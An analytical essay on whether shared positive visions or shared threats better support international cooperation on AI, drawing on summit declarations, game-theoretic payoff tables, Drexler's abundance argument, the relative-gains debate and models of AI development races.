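# Shared positive visions and shared threats as grounds for international cooperation on powerful technologies

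## The claim, its rivals and how to test them

States and companies that compete over a powerful technology sometimes agree to limit how they build or use it. They have done so for nuclear weapons, activity in outer space and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with very uneven results. Since 2023, governments have been looking for something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). The parties usually cite either a danger they all want to avoid or a good they all want to reach. Advocates disagree about which reason brings rivals together more reliably, and sceptics doubt that stated reasons matter at all.

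The AI summits have produced one declaration about a shared threat and another about a shared vision. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is about benefits "shared by humanity" and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Ninety countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund endorsed it, about three times as many parties as signed the Bletchley text. Neither declaration sets a limit that a signatory could break. It is harder to tell whether rivals accept real limits more readily when they are working towards a future that all of them want.

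### What counts as a shared positive vision

A shared positive vision is a future that several rival parties all want and publicly treat as a common aim. A government's hopeful description of a future in which its own side has won does not qualify, because its rivals do not want that future. A future that two governments both want only in private does not qualify either, because their private wishes do not change what each expects of the other. Threat-based coordination, by contrast, is cooperation whose stated reason is a danger that all parties want to avoid.

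Shared positive visions take three forms, which demand different amounts from the parties. A declared aim is a statement of a common goal, such as a summit communiqué, and takes almost no money or effort to make. In a joint project, the parties work together towards the goal. On the International Space Station, for example, the partners commit money and staff, and each can see whether the others contribute. In a benefit bargain, a party gets access to a technology's benefits in return for accepting limits on its use. The standard example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

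Proposals for AI do not always fit neatly into these categories. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, reports on a 2019 meeting about cooperation on AI that would match the full range of human abilities. One proposal was for a joint project in which researchers would develop advanced AI together, starting with health, at a government-funded centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Another was for a legal instrument committing AI companies to share profits above some very high level. This resembles a benefit bargain, but the people who receive the money promise nothing in return. The distinction will matter for the evidence because, when a real benefit bargain holds, the payment may explain its success just as well as the shared hope does.

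### Hope, fear and interests

The case for hope takes its vocabulary from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining it instead as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of possible futures weighted by their probability. They called the opposite, an event that leaves much more expected value after it than before, an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one, and escape from a worldwide tyranny that had looked permanent would be another. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential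 catastrophe*, accepts eucatastrophe as a natural inverse of catastrophe and asks how useful the concept is in practice.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord offered definitions, and observed that some people try to avert particular threats while others try to build a world that could cope with whatever comes, but they did not make a claim about cooperation. Allison Duettmann connected these ideas to cooperation. She founded the website existentialhope.com and later became president of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes beneficial technology. She told Conn (2018), in *Planning for Existential Hope*, that she wanted the site to "generate common knowledge to catalyze more directed coordination toward beautiful futures". The stated purpose of the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* programme is still coordination, and the report on the 2019 meeting recommends realistic positive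 stories about AI as a way of "inspiring cooperation" and reducing fear.

The strongest version of the claim is that a shared dream gives rivals common ground in a way that a shared threat does not. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He writes that people need a future in which everyone is better off to make them "rise above their squabbles", and that fear is a motive too, "but it's not enough". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that both the enthusiasts for faster AI and the advocates of safety had failed to give people something inspiring to fight for. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, Rudolf and Florence add that talk of catastrophe may help to cause it. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited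 his interest in advanced AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject.

Most of this concerns why individuals join a field, stay in it or lose heart. The claim that a government sharing a positive vision with its rival will let that rival inspect a laboratory would need separate evidence. Who describes the vision also matters. Amodei said that one reason he talks mostly about risks is that AI companies praising AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists", and a rival state has more reason to be suspicious than a reader does.

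The case for fear starts from the observation that people "converge more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing", as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it. Nearly every moral outlook condemns extinction, mass suffering and permanent loss of control, but a description of the good future has to choose among outlooks, and the choice divides people. Advocates of hope are aware of this problem. Duettmann took part in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), whose topics included how one vision could cover the values of billions of people. In *Existential Hope Day 2023*, Duettmann and Erkers (2023) collected six scenarios from a one-day workshop in San Francisco. One had people living in planted spaceships, another had flying electric bicycles over the countryside,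 and a third had an economy with a universal basic income and a "true truth system". These futures are not incompatible, but a friendly, self-selected group did not arrive at one aim in a day, and Washington and Beijing start much further apart.

The usual reply is to limit the vision to things nobody opposes, such as cures for cancer and cheap energy. *Mapping Positive Visions* objects that this does not resolve the difficult conflicts, because positional goods stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. A positional good, such as military primacy, is one that a party can have only if others lack it. The essay still favours more work on positive visions, arguing that nobody can navigate "by negation alone". It describes a compromise in which parties aim at a waypoint, a safe state with many options still open, from which people with different values could decide later where to go. Rivals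 might share that vision, but it is very nearly the same as avoiding disaster, so the two camps are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

Governments that agree something would be a disaster may still disagree about how likely it is, whose conduct would cause it, or who should pay to prevent it. Two governments may both fear an uncontrollable AI system, yet each may decide it is safest to build advanced AI before the other does.

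The remaining position dismisses both motives. As Thomas Hobbes put it in 1651, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Its proponents say that states sign what suits them, keep the promises that others can check, and abandon an agreement once they can gain more by cheating. They see declarations of common purpose as what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Many add that states care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival, so a deal that enriches both can still fail if it enriches one faster. The American endorsement in New Delhi would not surprise them. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) took it as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance of AI.

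Writers on the hopeful side concede much of this. *Mapping Positive Visions* makes cooperation under abundance depend on several conditions: no single actor can impose an outcome, attacking a cooperator loses the attacker more than it gains, and the parties care more about their own gains than about their rank. Rudolf and Florence expect AI to reduce war, but through easier negotiation, better forecasts of who would win and enforceable contracts. These are changes in interests and verification, and they don't require a shared vision.

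### Two games

Much of the disagreement is about which strategic problem the rivals face. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each cooperate, by developing AI only as fast as safety research can keep up, or defect, by racing ahead. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values. The first table shows the prisoner's dilemma.

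| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A defects whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Moving to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Both would welcome it, but neither can bring it about alone.

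The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this stag hunt, A's best move depends on what B does. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets nothing by cooperating and still gets 3 by defecting. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 3, so A cooperates only when p exceeds three quarters. Two developers who both prefer mutual cooperation may therefore both defect, because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

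A public vision could help with this. If both parties announce the same aim, and each knows that the other heard the announcement and knows they heard it too, p may rise past the threshold. Game theorists call this shared awareness common knowledge, the phrase Duettmann used for what her website was meant to produce. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement doesn't help and may do harm. A's expected payoff is 1 + 4p from defecting and 3p from cooperating, so the advantage of defecting is 1 + p, which grows with A's trust in B.

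Even in a stag hunt, a player's promise to cooperate may reveal little about what the player will do. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who intends to defect may still want the other to cooperate. This happens if a hare hunter catches more hares while his neighbour waits for the stag. A developer that means to race likewise gains when its rival slows down, so it has good reason to profess the common aim, and the rival has reason to discount what it hears. A joint project is better evidence of intent, because a party that plans to defect would have to waste money on it.

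To escape the prisoner's dilemma, the parties have to change the game. A benefit bargain can do that. If each side receives something worth more than 2 points for cooperating, and loses it by defecting, cooperation becomes the better move whatever the other does. Repetition can also change the game. Suppose each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and each party either always defects, or cooperates until the other first defects and then defects from then on. Two conditional cooperators can expect 30 points each over the whole game. Against a conditional cooperator, a party that always defects can expect 14 and leaves the other with 9. Two constant defectors can expect 10 each. Each party now does best by matching the other's strategy, which makes this a stag hunt, so a shared vision could again help them choose cooperation. But the arrangement collapses if the parties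 cannot see each other's moves, so on this reading verification has to come first and the vision may help afterwards.

The tables give no reason to prefer hope to fear. In the stag hunt, the confidence A needs is the hare payoff divided by the stag payoff, here 3/4. Raising the stag payoff to 12, much as the engineer Eric Drexler argues AI-driven abundance would do, lowers that threshold to 1/4. Persuading both sides that racing is dangerous has the same effect if it cuts the hare payoff to 1 while the stag payoff stays at 4. Any advantage of hope or fear must therefore come from what people believe, how they react to it and whom they trust, which can only be settled with evidence.

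### Four measures and one difficulty

"Success" in cooperation can mean several things, and the cases in this history often do well on one measure and badly on another. Breadth is how many of the parties that matter join an agreement. Depth is how much the agreement requires them to do that they would not have done anyway. Compliance is whether they do what they agreed to do, and durability is whether the cooperation survives a later quarrel between them. The New Delhi declaration has great breadth, since the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all joined it, but almost no depth, because its initiatives are voluntary. Even perfect compliance with it would therefore be little evidence of success. Breadth and depth often trade off because more governments are willing to sign an agreement that demands less of them.

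A fair test is difficult mainly because nearly every real case mixes hope and fear. The Bletchley signatories warned of AI's dangers but began with its "enormous global opportunities". Amodei wants both motives at once. Sometimes the difference is only one of wording. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that under Bostrom's definition, which compares the actual future with the best one within reach, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is a catastrophe. A treaty to secure a flourishing future could therefore have the same clauses as one to prevent its loss.

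Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments may choose hopeful language because relations have already improved, or because they have nothing demanding to agree on. Hopeful agreements would then look broad and friendly even if the language had no effect. The order of events helps a little, because a vision that appears only after a deal is done cannot have produced it. It also helps to ask what each party gave up and what it received in exchange. Experimenters can change the message while holding the payoffs fixed, which historians cannot do, but experimental subjects usually play for small sums and face no military risk.

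## When the prize is large: models of hope

Drexler's case for hope is that if a technology makes everyone vastly richer, self-interest is enough to make rivals share, even if they don't trust or like each other any more than before. He made this case at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018 and again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto improvement" and "utopia", and describes a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

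### Why abundance might make greed a bad bet

The argument starts from a fixed quantity of resources, where anything one party gains the other loses. Ordinary growth changes this only a little. Suppose two parties hold half a unit each and the total grows by 50 per cent. Both could now gain, but if one takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15, which is worth fighting over. If the total grows a thousandfold instead, a party that takes 90 per cent leaves the other with 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

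Drexler then adds diminishing returns by measuring the value of resources by their logarithm. Every doubling counts the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. After a thousandfold expansion, getting half of the total is a huge improvement on today, and getting nine tenths is only slightly better than half.

The last step in the argument is that "greed brings risk." A party that tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance and may lose what it would have had by sharing. Since the extra share is also worth little, the best plan is to aim for a division that the others will regard as reasonably fair.

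Drexler's argument applies only if AI brings the whole expansion within the planning horizon of a single decision. At 3.5 per cent a year, roughly the historical rate he gives for the world economy, a 50 per cent expansion takes about 12 years and a thousandfold expansion takes about 200, longer than any government plans for.

The table below illustrates this with example numbers. It adds the assumption that a party that tries to take 90 per cent and fails stays where it is today, with half a unit and no share of the growth. Gains are measured from today's position. The last column shows the chance of success above which a grab beats an equal split.

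| Growth of the total | Value of resources | Gain from an equal split | Gain from a successful grab | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 1,000 times | Logarithmic | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |
| 1.5 times | Linear | 0.25 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 1,000 times | Linear | 499.5 | 899.5 | 56% |

With logarithmic utility, abundance raises the chance of success needed to justify the gamble from a level a confident general might accept to near certainty. With linear utility, where the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, the required chance never exceeds five ninths, however large the growth. The result therefore depends largely on diminishing returns, which are a fair assumption about a person's consumption but less clearly about a state's military power.

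The assumption about failure matters just as much. If a party that fails still receives 10 per cent of the enlarged total, the required chance of success is 73 per cent at any rate of growth, because with logarithmic utility the step from 50 to 90 per cent is always worth the same amount. Growth therefore discourages a grab only if a party that fails would lose its share of that growth. If failure instead means a ruinous war that leaves the grabber with a tenth of what it has today, the required chance is 82 per cent with growth of 1.5 times and 94 per cent with growth of 1,000 times. In that case, most of the deterrence comes from fear of war rather than from the size of the prize.

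Drexler partly answers this in a footnote to the essay. He thinks the logarithm overstates the appeal of the larger share, since most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. If leaders feel the same way, the difference in value between half and nine tenths of an enormous total shrinks towards nothing, and even modest losses from conflict outweigh it.

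### Rivals who count each other's gains

A government offered half of an enormous total will still worry about what its rival will do with the other half. Joseph Grieco gave this realist objection its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that because no higher authority protects states from each other, each has to guard its relative position and may refuse a deal that would make it much richer if its partner would gain more. Kenneth Waltz, quoted in an Open University course, similarly wrote that even large gains for both sides do not bring cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

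Grieco expressed the idea in a formula, U = V − k(W − V), where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula leaves more room for cooperation than Grieco's prose suggests. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because U is positive, the state should accept, even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objected that Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally who gains more from the alliance, because the alternative is worse.

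The same formula applies to the stag hunt described earlier, in which two cooperators get 4 each, and a party that defects on a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting on a cooperator is now worth 3 + 3k, because the defector also values being 3 ahead. When k is above one third, this exceeds 4 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But if abundance raises the payoff from cooperating to 12, k has to be above 3 for the game to change in this way. Cooperation can therefore survive considerable rivalry when the shared prize is large, though no amount of growth will persuade a state to cooperate if it cares only about its rank.

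How large k is in practice depends on why states care about their rivals' gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced this concern to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had built it into states' preferences. On Powell's view, a government worries about a rival's gain when the rival could use it to attack successfully, and might stop worrying if attack became hopeless. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the concern is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states, but matters much less among several states or when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

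In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal offered a further proof that his result about the number of states did not rest on the disputed assumptions. The exchange did not settle the dispute. For AI, Snidal's result is less reassuring than it sounds, because he made an exception for situations that a few states dominate, and the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

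Drexler's reply is that growth need not change anyone's rank. In his 2018 talk, he imagined ending poverty while preserving relative wealth. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, and the poorest would have "only" orbital spacecraft. He said he was serious. If every party's holdings grow in proportion, no party gains on another, so the realist's worry doesn't arise. But the parties would have to agree on the proportion and believe that it will last, and a rising state has little reason to accept its present rank as permanent.

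### Power, disbelief and the last scramble

Some things, such as disputed territory, stay fixed in supply even if wealth grows a thousandfold. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of a settlement between India and China in which China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. Even if goodwill followed, the division was a relative loss for India.

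Drexler accepts in the 2024 essay that positional goods limit the argument. He thinks a vast increase in total resources would partly ease this limit, because the rich could stay proportionally richer while everyone had a high standard of living. He expects other goods to cause less conflict, since some wants can be satisfied and one person can use information without depriving another of it. But he offers no such remedy for power over other people, and concedes that the value people place on it "remains problematic".

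In a security dilemma, each side builds weapons that it regards as defensive, the other side sees a threat, and both keep arming. Drexler thinks advanced technology could produce defences so effective, and so plainly useless for attack, that both sides could stop. A rival's wealth would then no longer be dangerous, which is the kind of changed constraint that would matter in Powell's account. But this is the least developed of Drexler's replies, though it matters most to a realist, because the essay asserts that such stability is possible and leaves the argument for another occasion.

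A defensive technology would have to overcome at least two difficulties. First, if one side gets a working shield before the other, it can attack without fear of retaliation, and its rival may see the shield as preparation for war. Second, states want arms for more than defence and conquest. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), arms also give a state an advantage in bargaining over disputes, and two states can limit their military competition only as far as the risk of war allows. A defensive technology would need to remove that bargaining advantage too.

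The obstacle Drexler discussed most was disbelief. In 2018 he said there was no overlap between the technologies policymakers found credible and those that physics and engineering made realistic. Governments cannot plan around abundance they regard as science fiction, but the illustration above suggests that they would not need much confidence in it. If a leader gives the thousandfold expansion one chance in ten, and otherwise expects growth of 1.5 times, the grab must succeed 64 per cent of the time to be worthwhile, up from 41 per cent. The harder task is persuading governments that give the expansion no chance to give it one in ten, and making sure each side knows the other has changed its view too.

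Drexler proposed starting from less exotic versions of the same future, with cheap solar power standing in for energy on the scale of the solar system and widespread automation for the physical limits of manufacturing. Researchers and former officials could discuss these in "track two" diplomacy, unofficial talks between people who do not bind their governments, and could draft agreements for contingencies that ministers do not yet take seriously. He expected that reality would eventually give a "hard shove" and old assumptions would collapse. A worked-out alternative would then be ready, "with everyone knowing that everyone else knows" it was worth trying. This is the clearest account of how a positive vision could help rivals coordinate. The vision's role is modest, since people prepare it in advance but the motive for using it comes from events.

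Belief in a large prize could also start a scramble for control of the technology. Drexler thinks that a future of great abundance makes it absurd to fight over resources in the South China Sea. On his assumptions that is right, but it does not make it absurd to fight over the source of the abundance. Control of the technology looks most valuable once everyone believes in the prize, and a party that expects an early lead to determine how the benefits are later shared has a reason to seize that lead.

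A related problem arises if the expansion comes gradually. Seventeen successive expansions of 50 per cent multiply the total almost a thousandfold, but a government that looked only one step ahead would face the first row of the table each time. It would find a grab attractive whenever the chance of success was above 41 per cent. The essay states that its argument needs what is in effect "a single-step decision", so leaders have to see the whole expansion at once and early enough to bargain over it.

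### Prizes that one party can win

In most models of AI races, the prize goes mainly to whoever arrives first, which is the case where Drexler's argument is weakest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

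A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets the values in between as proportions, so an enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

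If nobody knows how capable anyone is, a team that slightly reduces its safety gains a better chance of winning, which is worth more the higher its enmity. It also runs a greater risk of disaster when it would have won anyway. When these effects balance, safety is μ/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. If this exceeds 1, the teams are fully safe. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which all capabilities are public. For two teams and μ = 0.5, where cutting corners matters a great deal, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

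| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues list "agreeing to common aims" among the ways to lower it, along with building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects. Advocates of shared visions can cite this, but the paper assumes the link, and its mathematics does not show whether announcing a common aim changes enmity at all.

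The right-hand column is a reason not to treat openness as a cure, because teams that can see how close their rivals are will cut more corners to stay ahead. In this model, however, teams see only each other's capability. Arms control requires verifying restraint, which the model doesn't address because it includes no agreement for anyone to check compliance with.

In the model, "enmity" measures how much worse it is for a team to lose than to win. A prize that only the winner collects creates enmity even between teams that bear each other no ill will. Suppose winning is worth 2 and losing leaves a team with the 1 it already has. Its enmity is 0.5, and with two uninformed teams the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If winning is worth 10 and losing still leaves 1, enmity rises to 0.9 and the risk to 72 per cent. If the winner's success is worth 10 to the winner and 9 to everyone else, enmity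 falls to 0.1 and both teams choose complete safety. A larger prize can therefore make the race much more dangerous or stop it, depending on how much of the gain the losers share. Bova and colleagues get a similar effect from a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits, which reduces the enmity that affects each firm's choices.

### How much of the racing comes from the contest

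In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the effect. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Without one, each lab keeps a certain value whether or not it wins, and one lab also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

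The labs go faster than they would under a rule that set one research share for all of them, because they are competing for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The other two labs bear the rest, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Gan measures the combined effect by how much another month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 per cent a month, to make up for what is lost by waiting. For a racing lab it is about 8.3 per cent, of which the externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points and the contest for 7.5.

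| Forces acting on the labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that reduction depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction. If he removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for 39 per cent of the reduction. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives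 three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

These figures depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's large part in the monthly figure therefore mostly follows from how he set up the model, as he acknowledges. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap when removed first, 20 per cent when removed second and 44 per cent on average, so the externality explains more of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, or the period lasts less than about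 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Each lab in Gan's model also chooses its research share only once, so the labs cannot respond to each other over time as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of a common danger.

The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size. One of Gan's checks varies the value of the prize, which bears directly on the case for hope. In his baseline, the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, the labs use 50 per cent of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If the prize is worth the same as what each lab keeps, and the contest is otherwise as sensitive to speed as before, those figures fall to 8 and 49 per cent. If the prize is worth nine times what each lab keeps, the labs use 95 per cent,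 the most the model permits, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent.

Gan finds two other ways to slow the labs to the pace of the common rule or close to it. The rule itself leaves the prize as large as ever, but because all the labs arrive together, speed no longer helps any of them win it. Publishing every research finding fully and immediately would also work, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they release. A declared aim does not change these incentives, and a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would still gain by speeding up. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, which lets each company set its own speed, does not slow the race in the model.

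### Shared upside and the gains from defecting

The models disagree less than they seem to, because Drexler and the race modellers describe different prizes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) provides terms for describing the difference. It lists five factors that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly if others do. One is trust that the others will cooperate, and the other four concern payoffs. "Shared upside" is a high value for everyone when all cooperate, and "shared downside" is a heavy loss for everyone when nobody does. "Low exposure" means a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't, and "low advantage" means it gains little by defecting when others cooperate.

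In the stag hunt, shared upside and shared downside both lower the confidence a party needs that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. However, abundance is not always shared upside. Raising the payoff from mutual cooperation to 12 lowered the threshold from three quarters to one quarter only because the payoff from defecting on a cooperator stayed at 3. If the same technology raises the payoff from defecting on a cooperator to 11, the threshold returns to three quarters. If it raises that payoff to 13, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a party does better by defecting even when it is certain the other will cooperate.

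Askell and colleagues hope that better information will help, and they list an "unwarranted focus on relative gains" among the misconceptions worth correcting. They also point out that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. But they acknowledge that a sudden leap in capability might let one company undermine its competitors or seize resources. A company that expects such a leap is right to worry about who gets there first. A rival could reassure it only by offering a claim on the proceeds that still holds after the rival has won.

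## When the danger is shared: models of fear

Rivals who cannot guarantee each other a share of the gains may still want to avoid the same loss. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped American thinking about nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies are rarely opposed on everything, because some outcomes are terrible for both. Their shared interest in avoiding those outcomes can lead them to hold back. They need not like each other or want the same future, as long as each sees that its own conduct could bring about such an outcome.

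### Two firms and a safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this kind of self-interest would slow AI development without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

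The danger depends on D, which is how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety. If D is zero or less, there is no risk. If D is positive, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at a rate λ(D), which never falls as D grows. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β.

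Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, they advance at speed g and run no risk. With future profits discounted at rate r, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If the hazard λ is the same at every distance, racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Racing brings faster growth but adds the hazard, so pacing is better for both firms when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). For hazards that rise with distance, Fudenberg and Koh substitute an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

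A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g for a while, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up part of its growth. Above this cutoff, the leader slows even though the rival does not. The table uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2) with a constant hazard, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

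| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, both firms prefer to race, so they are not trapped in it. The public might not share that preference, since a disaster enters the model only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Similarly, each lab in Gan's model bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds.

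Between the cutoffs, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader slows down and lets it catch up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader races at once, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396.

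Patience makes firms more willing to pace when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst risks of a race come late and patient firms give them more weight. With a constant hazard, patience doesn't move the cutoffs. Faster safety research also favours pacing, since firms then give up less growth by doing so. But a danger can become too large to restrain anyone. If the frontier is already far ahead of safety, the leader races on, because pausing would leave it exposed to the risk from its existing models and it would lose growth for a long time while safety caught up.

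All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. In practice, AI companies have internal models that outsiders learn about only later. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it where the rival can see it. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. For the table's numbers, the longest tolerable lag is 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. With a longer lag, both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each does better by cheating, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could shorten the lag by working inside the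 companies.

### What a shared aim could add

At intermediate hazards, a publicly shared aim could serve as what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each party to expect the others to choose it. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place beforehand, and many chose Grand Central station at noon. A public aim might likewise lead two developers to expect pacing from each other. This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's model, which does not include announcements.

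Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also give expectations a large role. They concede that a country may be right to race if its opponent is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country's own behaviour affects its opponent's.

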